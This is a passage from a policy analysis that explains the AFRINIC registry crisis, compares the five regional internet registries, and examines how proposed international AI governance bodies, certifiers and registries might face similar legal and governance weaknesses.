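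An arbitrator could still have settled the contract dispute much earlier. But the court orders that harmed AFRINIC most were interim ones, and version 3 guarantees that courts can continue to supervise interim measures. That protects members while they wait for a hearing, but it also means that a court could freeze a registry's bank account or cancel its election even if the registry has an arbitration clause.

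Arbitration would not have covered many of the other cases either. A petition to dissolve a company or appoint a receiver depends on company law, and several of the claimants were not arguing about their own service agreements. According to AFRINIC's list, Cloud Innovation also sought judicial review against the prime minister and constitutional relief against the state of Mauritius in August 2025. Neither defendant had signed AFRINIC's service agreement, so an arbitration clause in it could not have covered those disputes.

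## Why AFRINIC failed when other registries did not

People who followed AFRINIC's crisis disagree about whether it was essentially a contract dispute, the kind of problem an arbitration clause would have helped with most. AFRINIC and its allies say a company set out to disable its regulator. If they are right, similar institutions mainly need protection from lawsuits. Lu Heng says AFRINIC was a record-keeper that claimed powers it never had, which would mean such institutions need narrower powers. Others blame the gap between AFRINIC's fees and the market price of addresses, or the decision to govern a continent's addresses under private law.

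### A campaign to disable a regulator

In March 2026 AFRINIC's board told members that the registry had faced "legal warfare" since it tried to make Cloud Innovation comply with the service agreement. AFRINIC sees the lawsuits, which included freezing its accounts and petitioning to dissolve it, as clear evidence of an intention to paralyse it.

ARIN's chief executive had made a similar case during the freeze, in *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System* (Curran, 2021). He described AFRINIC's questions to Cloud Innovation as an ordinary review of a kind ARIN also carries out. He also explained how the company's addresses reached customers abroad. A South African provider announced whole blocks, while providers in Hong Kong and the United States announced smaller pieces of the same blocks. Routers follow the more specific announcement, so most of the traffic went outside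 Africa even though the blocks seemed to be in South Africa. Curran thought AFRINIC was within its rights to reclaim the addresses, but he left the decision to the Mauritian court.

ICANN came to this view more slowly. When the court appointed a receiver, ICANN (2023) referred to AFRINIC's "governance struggles". By July 2025, ICANN's chief executive was calling the petition to dissolve AFRINIC the latest attempt by a single member to gain control of it.

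Some of Cloud Innovation's actions are hard to explain as self-defence. It tried to seize AFRINIC's unused addresses, and later it asked a court to stop the registry from issuing addresses to anybody. But in July 2022 the judge who reviewed its requests for protection found that each one followed a new move by AFRINIC. Other claimants with their own grievances brought some of the lawsuits. Cloud Innovation's intentions could explain only part of the collapse, because a hostile litigant also needs a court that grants its requests and a target that can't withstand the resulting orders.

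### A record-keeper that claimed too much

Lu says he agrees with the slogan "IP for Africa" but not with how AFRINIC applies it. He most recently criticised the transfer policy that AFRINIC ratified on 4 February 2026, which marks every address from its pool as regional and bars transfers to other regions. He calls this "a land claim made by a filing clerk", arguing that AFRINIC's addresses came from a global pool and that an address works only because networks everywhere accept that one network uses it. He also quotes AFRINIC's staff, who expected the policy to have little effect on revenue because members could not take their addresses to other registries. This suggests that AFRINIC has a financial interest in a rule it defends as good for Africa.

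In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, Lu extends the argument to multistakeholder bodies in general. He says that people affected by a decision do not gain the power to authorise it by attending a meeting. Sessions at ICANN's 85th meeting averaged 47 in-person attendees.

Lu's side has a better argument about timing. BTW Media, Lu's outlet, holds that a registry loses legitimacy if it reinterprets its rules "after capital has already been committed". Cloud Innovation, which received its last block in September 2016, maintained in 2021 that AFRINIC's regional limits covered only addresses issued after March 2017. Owen DeLong, a network engineer who had Cloud Innovation as a client, disliked Lu's business model but told NANOG (2021), a mailing list for North American network operators, that existing policy allowed it. Another participant replied that AFRINIC had never permitted such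 leasing and had said so publicly. In *AFRINIC placed in receivership*, Delong (2023) gave AFRINIC's leadership at least an equal share of the blame.

The main difficulty for this explanation is the service agreement, which let Cloud Innovation use the addresses for the need it had described "and for no other purpose". AFRINIC doesn't need a public mandate to hold a member to a contract, although the court still has to decide what this one means. The 2026 transfer policy also can't have caused a dispute that began in 2020.

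Low participation does not distinguish AFRINIC from other registries either. BTW Media's *Membership data that cannot measure representation* reports that about 4 per cent of RIPE NCC's eligible members (801 of 19,665) voted at its general meeting in October 2025. AFRINIC's turnout a month earlier was about 20 per cent.

### Cheap addresses and a risky fight

Milton Mueller and his colleagues at the Internet Governance Project attribute the dispute to AFRINIC giving out addresses for far less than they were worth. In August 2021 the project estimated that Lu leased addresses for $2 to $3 each per year. At those rates, Cloud Innovation's full holding would bring in $12.6 million to $18.9 million a year, or two to three times AFRINIC's income in 2025. The real figure is probably lower, since the company may not have leased every address.

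In this account, scarcity created the temptation, but AFRINIC's attempt to take the addresses back caused the crisis. Cloud Innovation answered AFRINIC's first letter in July 2020 and heard nothing for eight months. In March 2021 AFRINIC claimed it could end the agreement "in its sole discretion" and reclaim the whole holding. The Internet Governance Project thought AFRINIC was copying ARIN's action against Micfo. But Micfo had committed fraud, while AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking a rule whose meaning was debatable. Internet providers often change how they use addresses, so AFRINIC could have used the same rule against many other members. Unlike ARIN, AFRINIC had no clear policy on how often it could review a holder.

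The group also called Cloud Innovation's response "legal terrorism". It proposed that the company drop its punitive lawsuits and keep only an injunction protecting its addresses until trial, and that AFRINIC seek a more proportionate remedy than taking back all the addresses. Even some of Cloud Innovation's opponents doubted AFRINIC's judgement. ISPA's *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025) describes the decision to pursue the company as a "big mistake", made when AFRINIC should have been dealing with its own employee's theft of addresses.

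Mueller's group considers courts a legitimate check on a private registry. It supported the injunctions that preserved Cloud Innovation's membership but questioned the freeze on AFRINIC's accounts, because AFRINIC was unlikely to flee with the money. It later welcomed the receivership.

The Internet Governance Project has been more critical of ICANN, which it accused of overreach for trying to replace AFRINIC's nomination committee in June 2025. That November, it said that ICANN had helped pay for Smart Africa's plan and then refused responsibility for it. In a letter the same month, Lindqvist (2025) wrote that ICANN had committed $40,000 to a general blueprint for Internet governance in Africa and had not asked for any proposals about AFRINIC.

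This explanation accounts for more than the other three. It shows why somebody would want millions of addresses, why they would seek them from AFRINIC and why the conflict began when it did. Its case for trusting the courts is weaker. Nkosi reported that a receivership meant to take six months was still running in November 2026. Mueller now warns AFRINIC against trying again to reclaim the addresses, partly because it couldn't reuse them for some time. That may be sensible in this case, but a registry that enforces its rules only against members too poor to sue would not be treating its members equally.

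### Private law and a continental resource

Advocates of digital sovereignty want states to control the digital resources their people depend on. They regard AFRINIC's addresses as a shared African resource and object that AFRINIC, a Mauritian company, holds them under ordinary commercial law. A judge in a commercial case has to consider the rights of the company and its opponent, but not necessarily the needs of the rest of the continent.

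In Zawya's *Crisis at Africa's internet registry threatens continent's digital sovereignty*, Thelma Quaye, a director at Smart Africa, warns that letting AFRINIC fail would be "as good as selling our freedom to Cloud Innovation". She fears that the company has enough addresses to start leasing them to Africans. The article says the company received them to support virtual private networks in Africa. Smart Africa has proposed a council of regulators that would give governments authority over AFRINIC, and its chief executive, Lacina Koné, wants governments to lead Internet governance.

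Lu's own outlet, BTW Media, gives some support to the legal part of this argument. Its *Mauritius Companies Act met the RIR model* acknowledges that the Act offered powerful remedies, such as court-appointed directors and receivership, but was not designed to keep a registry running.

Mueller replies that Africa has more than fifty sovereign states, so it is unclear which would be sovereign over AFRINIC's addresses. He also thinks the proposed council would leave AFRINIC's legal weaknesses in place and add political conflicts. His group warned in 2021 that governments could take over the registry only through national legislation, which would raise jurisdictional problems, or through a treaty, which would take years.

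### The Graduate Institute study

In 2026 Barhoumi and colleagues, students at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, tested two hypotheses about the crisis. The first was that registries are exposed to the market in addresses because no international legal framework protects them. The second was that governance by consensus can't resolve deep conflicts in poorer regions. They contacted 72 people, interviewed nine in March and April and studied court judgments and AFRINIC's documents.

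Several interviewees blamed AFRINIC's legal form. One called its registration under Mauritian company law a "fundamental limitation", and another thought the crisis might have gone differently if its headquarters had been elsewhere. They also pointed out that AFRINIC had no independent arbitration.

The study gives equal weight to failures inside AFRINIC. A former board chair said members had begun legal action against the registry before Cloud Innovation did. One interviewee blamed gaps in the bylaws and the service agreement, as well as the lack of a plan for replacing the chief executive. Another called the regional board seats the "biggest loophole" because they rewarded origin and personal connections over competence. The same interviewee recalled directors who never attended meetings. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that AFRINIC's legal exposure was necessary for the crisis but would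 not have caused it without these internal weaknesses.

Their finding on money is less convincing. One interviewee said that AFRINIC lacked the financial resilience for a long legal fight, but it had ample cash at the end of 2025. Some of that cash accumulated because AFRINIC had frozen hiring and for long periods could barely defend itself in court, so the balance doesn't show that it could have paid for a full defence in every case.

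Some of the study's other evidence is also weak. One interviewee said that only five to ten members typically vote in elections, although 484 voted in September 2025. The study cites the July 2022 judgment as evidence of "forum shopping" (picking the most favourable court), but the judge declined to call Cloud Innovation's application an abuse, and Mauritius was the natural place to sue a Mauritian company.

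The authors acknowledge that findings from one registry can't be generalised to the others, and that the dispute's legal risks may have affected who took part. Nine people gave interviews, one in eight of those contacted. They were academics, policy experts, campaigners and technical veterans, and the study does not identify any of them as working in the leasing business. The authors also say that Western registries survived because they had large reserves and protective legal environments, but they give no figures for the reserves and had no interviews that presented other regions' perspectives.

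### Five registries compared

All five registries ran short of IPv4 addresses, and none is a treaty organisation. The table compares them on these points and five others. Comparable figures for their reserves are not available, so the table uses their 2022 pledges to the joint stability fund as a rough substitute.

| | AFRINIC | APNIC | ARIN | LACNIC | RIPE NCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 shortage | Final /8 in 2017 | Final /8 in 2011 | Empty pool in 2015 | Low stock in 2014 | Final /8 in 2012 |
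| Contested holding | Cloud Innovation, 6.3 million | None comparable | Micfo, 757,760 | DDoS-Guard | None comparable |
| Legal form | Mauritian company | Australian company and trust | Virginia corporation | Uruguayan association | Dutch association |
| Host courts in address disputes | Froze accounts, stopped an election | No comparable case | Rejected Kremen's claims and Golestan's emergency request | No comparable case | No comparable case |
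| Pledge to the joint fund | $100,000 | $1.25 million | $250,000 | $100,000 | €1 million |
| Bylaws under pressure | Board lost its quorum | Rules tightened after 2023 election | No comparable test | No comparable test | No comparable test |
| Earlier corruption | Theft by an employee | None comparable | Fraud by an outsider | None comparable | None comparable |

Scarcity alone does not explain why AFRINIC failed and the other four registries did not. According to APNIC's *IP addressing in 2021* (2022), all five were close to using up their remaining pools by the end of 2021. Scarcity was probably necessary, though, because nobody would spend years in court over addresses worth nothing. AFRINIC also had the last free pool, which made it especially attractive to applicants.

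Private incorporation doesn't set AFRINIC much apart from the other registries either. LACNIC is a partial exception. In its early years, it told a RIPE meeting that Uruguay was recognising it as an international organisation, and Global Issues' *Montevideo Selected as Regional Internet Centre* (2012) reports that Uruguay gives international non-governmental bodies tax breaks. But BTW Media's *Uruguay's legal shelter for a continental registry* points out that being a recognised registry doesn't bring sovereign immunity. ARIN, APNIC and the RIPE NCC survived without even this degree of state recognition.

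The courts are harder to compare. American judges ruled for ARIN, but its opponents were a forger and a late claimant, and neither was a member with an arguable contract claim. Mauritian judges also rejected many of Cloud Innovation's applications, and no court in Australia, Uruguay or the Netherlands has faced a comparable set of requests.

Small reserves don't seem to have been the deciding factor in AFRINIC's failure, since LACNIC pledged no more to the joint fund than AFRINIC did. AFRINIC also held enough cash at the end of 2020 for about two years of spending.

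AFRINIC's bylaws made its crisis worse, because too few directors remained to hold an election under them. Speakers at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum argued that a registry's bylaws should change now that addresses are traded, according to Digital Watch's *Overcoming the Global Digital Divide* (2023). But the other registries have kept electing their boards, so their quorum rules have not been tested by similar injunctions.

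Earlier corruption probably also contributed indirectly. It damaged AFRINIC's reputation and led to the audit, and Mueller's group believes it made the new management too aggressive. ARIN's staff, by contrast, had uncovered the Micfo fraud themselves.

The registries also differed in when they checked large applicants. AFRINIC issued Cloud Innovation its first 1,048,576 addresses in July 2013. That year, according to Curran, Lu asked ARIN for more than a million addresses through another company, Outside Heaven. ARIN refused. Curran says that Lu repeatedly declined to provide information, that what he did provide was misleading and inconsistent, and that he planned to use the addresses outside ARIN's region. This is ARIN's account, and no court has ruled on it.

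At one time, RIPE NCC's rules let any member have 1,024 addresses and use them anywhere, according to the Internet Governance Project. Lu obtained addresses this way too, and RIPE NCC had no regional limit to enforce against him. LACNIC did reclaim some addresses after issuing them. A 2021 message on AFRINIC's mailing list mentions LACNIC's decision to revoke the addresses that DDoS-Guard, a company that protects websites from attacks, had obtained through Belize.

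AFRINIC, however, issued millions of addresses based on a stated need and challenged their use four to seven years later, when the holder had customers and a large income to defend. Refusing an application is much easier than reclaiming addresses already in use. This difference in timing is probably the most useful one among the registries, though the evidence comes from very few cases.

A comparison of five registries with one collapse can't show which of AFRINIC's problems was decisive, because AFRINIC differed from the others in several ways at once and any of these differences would explain the result equally well. It also can't show whether the other registries are robust or have never faced an opponent with so much at stake. The registries are not independent cases either, because they share policies and advice, and Lu has dealt with several of them. AFRINIC's own outcome is still uncertain,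 since the court has yet to decide the petition to dissolve it. The network engineer Amin Dayekh argues in CircleID's *Continuity Is Not Legitimacy* that an institution can keep operating after it has lost the acceptance its authority depends on, so survival may be a poor measure of success for the other four as well.

Court orders left AFRINIC's board without a quorum in 2022, and the bylaws then provided no practical way to restore it. A shortage of money is unlikely to have caused the loss of the board, because the freeze on AFRINIC's accounts had ended eight months earlier.

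## International AI institutions proposed or created since 2023

AFRINIC's opponents could sue it in an ordinary commercial court because it is an ordinary company. An international AI body might instead be a treaty organisation, a United Nations panel, a government office, a non-profit or only a signed statement. Its legal form largely determines who can sue it, who votes in it, who pays for it and how easily a member can leave. Writers usually classify such bodies by purpose. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), for example, distinguishes institutions that coordinate, analyse, develop or investigate. It also points out that institutions are hard to change once they exist, which is a good reason to think about legal form early.

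### The four models of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed four models for such institutions, and much of the present debate goes back to them. Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, so people from the companies that these institutions would oversee helped design the models.

| Model | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
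|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Little existing research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states adopt them, perhaps check compliance | Civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies | Slow standard-setting, reluctant states |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous technology |
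| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Ho and colleagues leave the legal form of most of these bodies open. The Governance Organization could be "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder", and the Safety Project need not belong to governments. They discuss whether states would join and whether standards could keep up with the technology, but not what would happen if somebody sued the institution. Unlike a multistakeholder non-profit, an intergovernmental organisation would normally have immunity from suit.

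### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether AI needs a single global institution. They drew on the history of trade and environmental treaties.

A central body has more influence over states than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate treaties can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for nearly three decades, although these gases strongly warm the climate. A single institution is also cheaper to take part in, which helps poorer states and campaign groups that can't send people to every meeting.

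However, large institutions take a long time to create. Nineteen countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, but 125 countries needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986. Strict rules also put states off joining, so a central body may have to choose between wide membership and real powers. It may also be easier to capture, because lobbyists have only one target. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that a scattered system also favors powerful companies and states, because they can afford to send representatives to every institution and weaker ones can't.

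They conclude that a well-designed central body would be valuable but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A bad body might discredit later attempts if it failed, or could block better ones if it survived without achieving anything. They suggest clauses that make an institution expire or require its members to renegotiate its terms periodically. ICP-2, which ICANN accepted in 2001 and still has not replaced, has no such clause.

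They argue that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. The experience of the number registries supports this, since the other four kept working while AFRINIC had no board. But an African network generally couldn't turn to another registry, so the arrangement protected the worldwide system much better than it protected AFRINIC's members. For AI institutions, the number of bodies may matter less than whether people who depend on a failed one can turn to another.

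### Treaty bodies with powers of inspection

Of the four models, only the Governance Organization might need to carry out inspections. Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check whether states have adopted and enforced recommended rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. Or inspectors could look for large data centres and visit them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The organization might also issue licences or certificates.

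States may resist the stricter kinds because they suspect that others will cheat, or that inspectors will learn their secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership. Members could also refuse AI products from countries without a certificate, as states can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack ICAO certification. A state that left such a treaty would then risk losing access to technology, computing power or export markets, even if the text allowed it to leave.

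An AI inspectorate with the IAEA's legal form would be in a very different position from AFRINIC. Governments are the IAEA's members, choose its head and fund it. The companies that run nuclear plants have no vote, and the agency is immune from suit in Austria, where it is based. A company with a complaint would ordinarily have to take it to its own government. This protects the inspectors from hostile lawsuits but leaves an honest company with little recourse if its government doesn't want to help.

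No global treaty body has such powers over AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, relies on a conference of its parties and on supervision within each country, and has no international inspectors.

### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described, and one of their co-authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. The panel first met in March 2026. Its first report came out on 1 July and covered seven fields, from security to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report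 on AI governance* (2026). The panel can assess evidence, but it can't order a government or a company to do anything.

A 1946 treaty protects the UN from lawsuits in national courts, so pressure on the panel is more likely to be political. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke warns that a scientific body of this kind needs both acceptance by governments and freedom from their influence, and loses authority when it can't balance the two. Ho and colleagues had noted that an AI panel would have less established science to draw on than the climate panel. A recent climate assessment drew on some 14,000 papers, whereas there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. An AI panel therefore has less evidence to support its findings when governments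 dispute them.

Money is another possible route to influence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it has assessed. Such ties wouldn't prove that anyone altered a finding. But immunity from lawsuits doesn't protect against this sort of problem, which calls for public declarations of interests and rules on when a member must stand aside.

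The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments that first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice.

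On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to go further and agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for poorer countries in applying the framework.

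His call leaves open the most difficult institutional question, which is who would provide independent oversight. A treaty inspectorate, a UN office or a group of national agencies could each do it. The timetable is also ambitious. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the plan. A non-binding framework could be ready much sooner than a treaty, but nobody would have to submit to its oversight.

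### Government institutes and voluntary declarations

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and these institutes work together in a network. The network first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It aims to make test methods and results easier to compare across countries.

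The network has little that anyone could seize or take over. Each government funds its own institute, appoints its head and can withdraw it from the network at will. A company that objected to a test would have to challenge the institute or its parent ministry, usually in that country's courts. An injunction there might stop one institute from publishing its results, but the others could continue if they had their own access to the model.

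Voluntary declarations are looser still. France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. In the full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public repository of non-sensitive findings and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company considerable room to decline.

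Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, published the same day, including Sakana AI, which isn't on the Dutch list. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Late signatures probably explain some of the difference. A registry has to know exactly who its members are, because they vote and pay fees, but an exact list matters much less for a declaration.

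The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, and it sets no common limits on risk. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions a separate agreement for American companies, focused mainly on self-regulation, that several top executives signed at a meeting with President Trump that September.

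Because a declaration creates no institution, it has no director, budget or bank account, and a court has no money to freeze and nothing to put into receivership. A customer or shareholder might conceivably sue a signatory for misleading the public about its commitments, though whether the case succeeded would depend on national law.

### Non-profits and licensed verifiers

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit based in San Francisco, has a legal form much closer to a registry's. Six companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, founded it in 2016, before the current wave of institutions. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) describes an organisation with more than 120 partners and a board that balances companies with public-interest groups. Companies donate, public-interest groups pay nothing, and philanthropists provide a growing share of the money.

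Leibowicz examined two of the Partnership's projects, a Facebook contest for software that detects AI-generated video and a voluntary framework for companies that make or distribute such material. Eighteen organisations, including the BBC, Google, OpenAI and the human rights group WITNESS, took part in at least one. Some critics think the Partnership is too close to industry. Leibowicz, who worked on both projects, replies that most partners are civil society organisations, many of which want to work with companies. That is a fair point about membership, but it doesn't show who has more influence, since the companies provide much of the money and decide whether to follow the guidance.

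The Frontier Model Forum is more plainly an industry body, financed and directed by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to share safety practices among developers of the most advanced models. Like the Partnership, it is an American non-profit, and a claimant could sue either in a US court. Both depend on money from the companies whose conduct they hope to improve, much as AFRINIC depends on fees from the members it checks. But a company can leave either one and keep operating, so it has much less reason to fight for control than a holder of millions of addresses does.

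A state can give private organisations more authority by licensing them to check AI systems. The European Union's AI Act does this with notified bodies, which test and certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. National authorities designate these bodies, many of which are private companies, and developers pay for the assessment. The Paris Call is similar in that it combines oversight by national authorities with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

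A notified body can refuse a certificate that a developer needs to sell its product, so the developer has a strong reason to contest the decision, normally in the body's home country. Competition between private verifiers offers some protection if one of them fails, because its customers can go elsewhere, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient verifier. The licensing authority has to prevent this, and a verifier could sue the authority for withdrawing its licence.

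### Registries of chips and AI agents

A registry of AI chips would record who holds the processors that train and run advanced models, so governments could notice if somebody was secretly assembling enough of them for a large project. Ho and colleagues argue that major AI efforts are easier to track because they need so much computing power, and they cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit to verify limits on training by monitoring chips. An international chip registry is still a proposal. At present, individual states control access to chips through export rules, such as the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

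The proposal leaves open who would run the registry. If a government agency ran it, ministers would appoint the agency's head, taxpayers would probably finance it, and chip owners could challenge its decisions as they challenge other official acts. A non-profit founded by chipmakers and data centre companies would be much more like AFRINIC, because it would have to monitor the property of the members who finance it. A large owner could have billions of dollars' worth of chips at stake.

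A chip can keep calculating after a registry deletes its entry, unlike an Internet address, which is useful only if other networks agree to carry its traffic. A chip registry would therefore need help from states, or from suppliers that refused to serve unregistered chips.

Registries for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are further along. One example is the registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It opened as a preview in September 2025 and lists services that agents can use. The protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that technology companies fund. A listing makes a service easier to find, but agents can also connect to unlisted services. Names are also plentiful, so an entry doesn't have the scarcity value of an IPv4 address.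 An entry could become much more valuable if banks or websites began to reject unregistered agents.

The table compares the examples on the points that matter most in a legal dispute.

| Form and example | Stage by late 2026 | What it controls | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Where it could be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspectorate, on the IAEA's model | Proposal | Inspections, perhaps licences | Member states | Member states | Mostly immune |
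| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report published | Its own assessments | General Assembly appoints members | Mainly the UN | Immune |
| Global Dialogue | First meeting held | An agenda for discussion | UN member states | Mainly the UN | Immune |
| Network of government institutes | In operation | Shared test methods | Each government | Each government | Courts of each country |
| Paris Call | Signed | Nothing directly | Nobody | Each signatory | No body to sue |
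| Partnership on AI | Founded 2016 | Voluntary guidance | Its mixed board | Companies and philanthropists | United States |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded 2023 | Shared industry practices | Member companies | Member companies | United States |
| EU notified bodies | Legal basis in force | Certificates for some systems | Their owners | Developers they assess | Home country |
| Chip registry | Proposal | A record of chip holders | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on its form |
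| MCP registry | Preview opened in 2025 | A list of services for agents | Mainly member companies | Member companies | United States |

### The argument for ICANN as a model

ICANN appeals to designers of AI institutions because it seems to avoid slow treaty-making. It has coordinated Internet names since 1998 without asking governments to ratify anything, and it lets companies and engineers help write the rules. Trager and colleagues treat it as a possible model, while Leibowicz uses only its definition of a multistakeholder process. Ho and colleagues don't list ICANN among the precedents for their four models, although Trager co-wrote their paper.

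Harré (2025) makes a more theoretical case in *From Firms to Computation*, starting from the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom. She studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and identified eight principles behind arrangements that last. Harré finds several of them in ICANN. It has defined groups of stakeholders, people affected by its rules help write them, and it undergoes regular independent reviews. Its sanctions range from community pressure to the removal of board members. Power is spread over several levels, which Ostrom's followers call polycentric governance.

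Harré's main evidence that ICANN can adapt is the 2016 transition, when the US government gave up its oversight role. ICANN's community replaced that oversight with stronger accountability rules and kept the basic structure. Harré counts this as a success and concludes that Ostrom's principles can work for global technology as well as for lobster fishing in Maine.

Harré's account of ICANN leaves out the number registries, including the lawsuits and attempts at capture. When the paper was published on 14 August 2025, AFRINIC was in receivership and still had no board. One of Ostrom's principles is that people need a cheap and accessible way to resolve conflicts. Harré blames the lack of one for the failure of an automated scheduling system at Amazon, but doesn't ask whether ICANN and the registries have one, even though AFRINIC's members could only go to court.

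Harré also argues that a polycentric system resists capture because many separate bodies can block a decision. This may well be true of ICANN's own policies, but an opponent of AFRINIC needed to disable only one registry. AFRINIC also had many of the features that Harré praises in ICANN, such as open policy meetings and an elected board, so these features can't be enough to make an institution secure.

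Still, one registry's crisis doesn't invalidate ICANN's record with domain names. Cihon and colleagues are less impressed by Internet governance as a whole. They describe authority scattered across many venues, including a UN forum that has no mandate even to consolidate common principles. The two papers disagree partly because Harré looks at one organisation with a narrow technical job, while Cihon and colleagues also include crime, human rights and warfare.

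ICANN is probably limited as a model mainly because its job is narrow. Network operators follow the registries voluntarily because they all benefit when addresses are unique. But an AI developer may gain a commercial advantage by ignoring a safety standard, particularly if its competitors obey it. ICANN is therefore a better precedent for a naming system for AI agents than for a body that has to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

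## Which weaknesses and safeguards would carry over to AI institutions

AFRINIC operated under one country's company law, address holders elected its board, and its decisions were worth far more than its annual budget. Vacancies on the board stopped it from deciding anything, nobody had authority to take over its work, and lawsuits discouraged people from taking part. An AI institution might share most of these weaknesses or hardly any, depending on its legal form and power.

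The closest match to AFRINIC is a private body that certifies AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the American version, a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws on such certifiers or auditors in 2026. California's law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The table compares private certifiers with three other forms of AI institution.

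| Weakness | Private certifier | Member-run non-profit or registry | Government institute | UN or treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions worth far more than the budget | Yes, if developers need its certificate | Only if an entry becomes valuable | Yes, if it can block a release | Yes for an inspectorate, no for a panel |
| One country's company law and courts | Yes | Yes | Courts, but not company law | Mostly immune |
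| The regulated choose who runs it | Indirectly, through fees and access | Yes, by voting | No, ministers do | No, states do |
| Vacancies stop decisions | Depends on bylaws | Depends on bylaws | Rarely | Yes, where all states must agree on appointments |
| No substitute | No, if others hold licences | Yes, for a single registry | Partly | Usually |
| Lawsuits deter participants | Yes | Yes | Outside groups more than staff | Outside groups more than officials |

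### High stakes and small budgets

Even at the lowest recent price, Cloud Innovation's addresses are worth about ten times AFRINIC's annual budget. An AI regulator could face a worse ratio. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, would license private auditors. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and apply audit rules to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Each of these developers would take in more than five times CAISI's authorised funding every year, and most of the private auditors would probably have far less money than CAISI.

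How much a developer would spend fighting a refusal depends on how much the refusal would hurt it. California's law is voluntary, so a developer can do without a certificate. Connecticut's pilot scheme gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which is useful to a company that expects lawsuits. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, though this does not mean that developers must pass them.

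Some proposals would give certifiers' decisions much greater consequences, so a certifier would become worth suing at about the time it became useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model based on independent tests. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that buyers, investors and insurers rely on certificates, which could have a similar effect without a licensing law.

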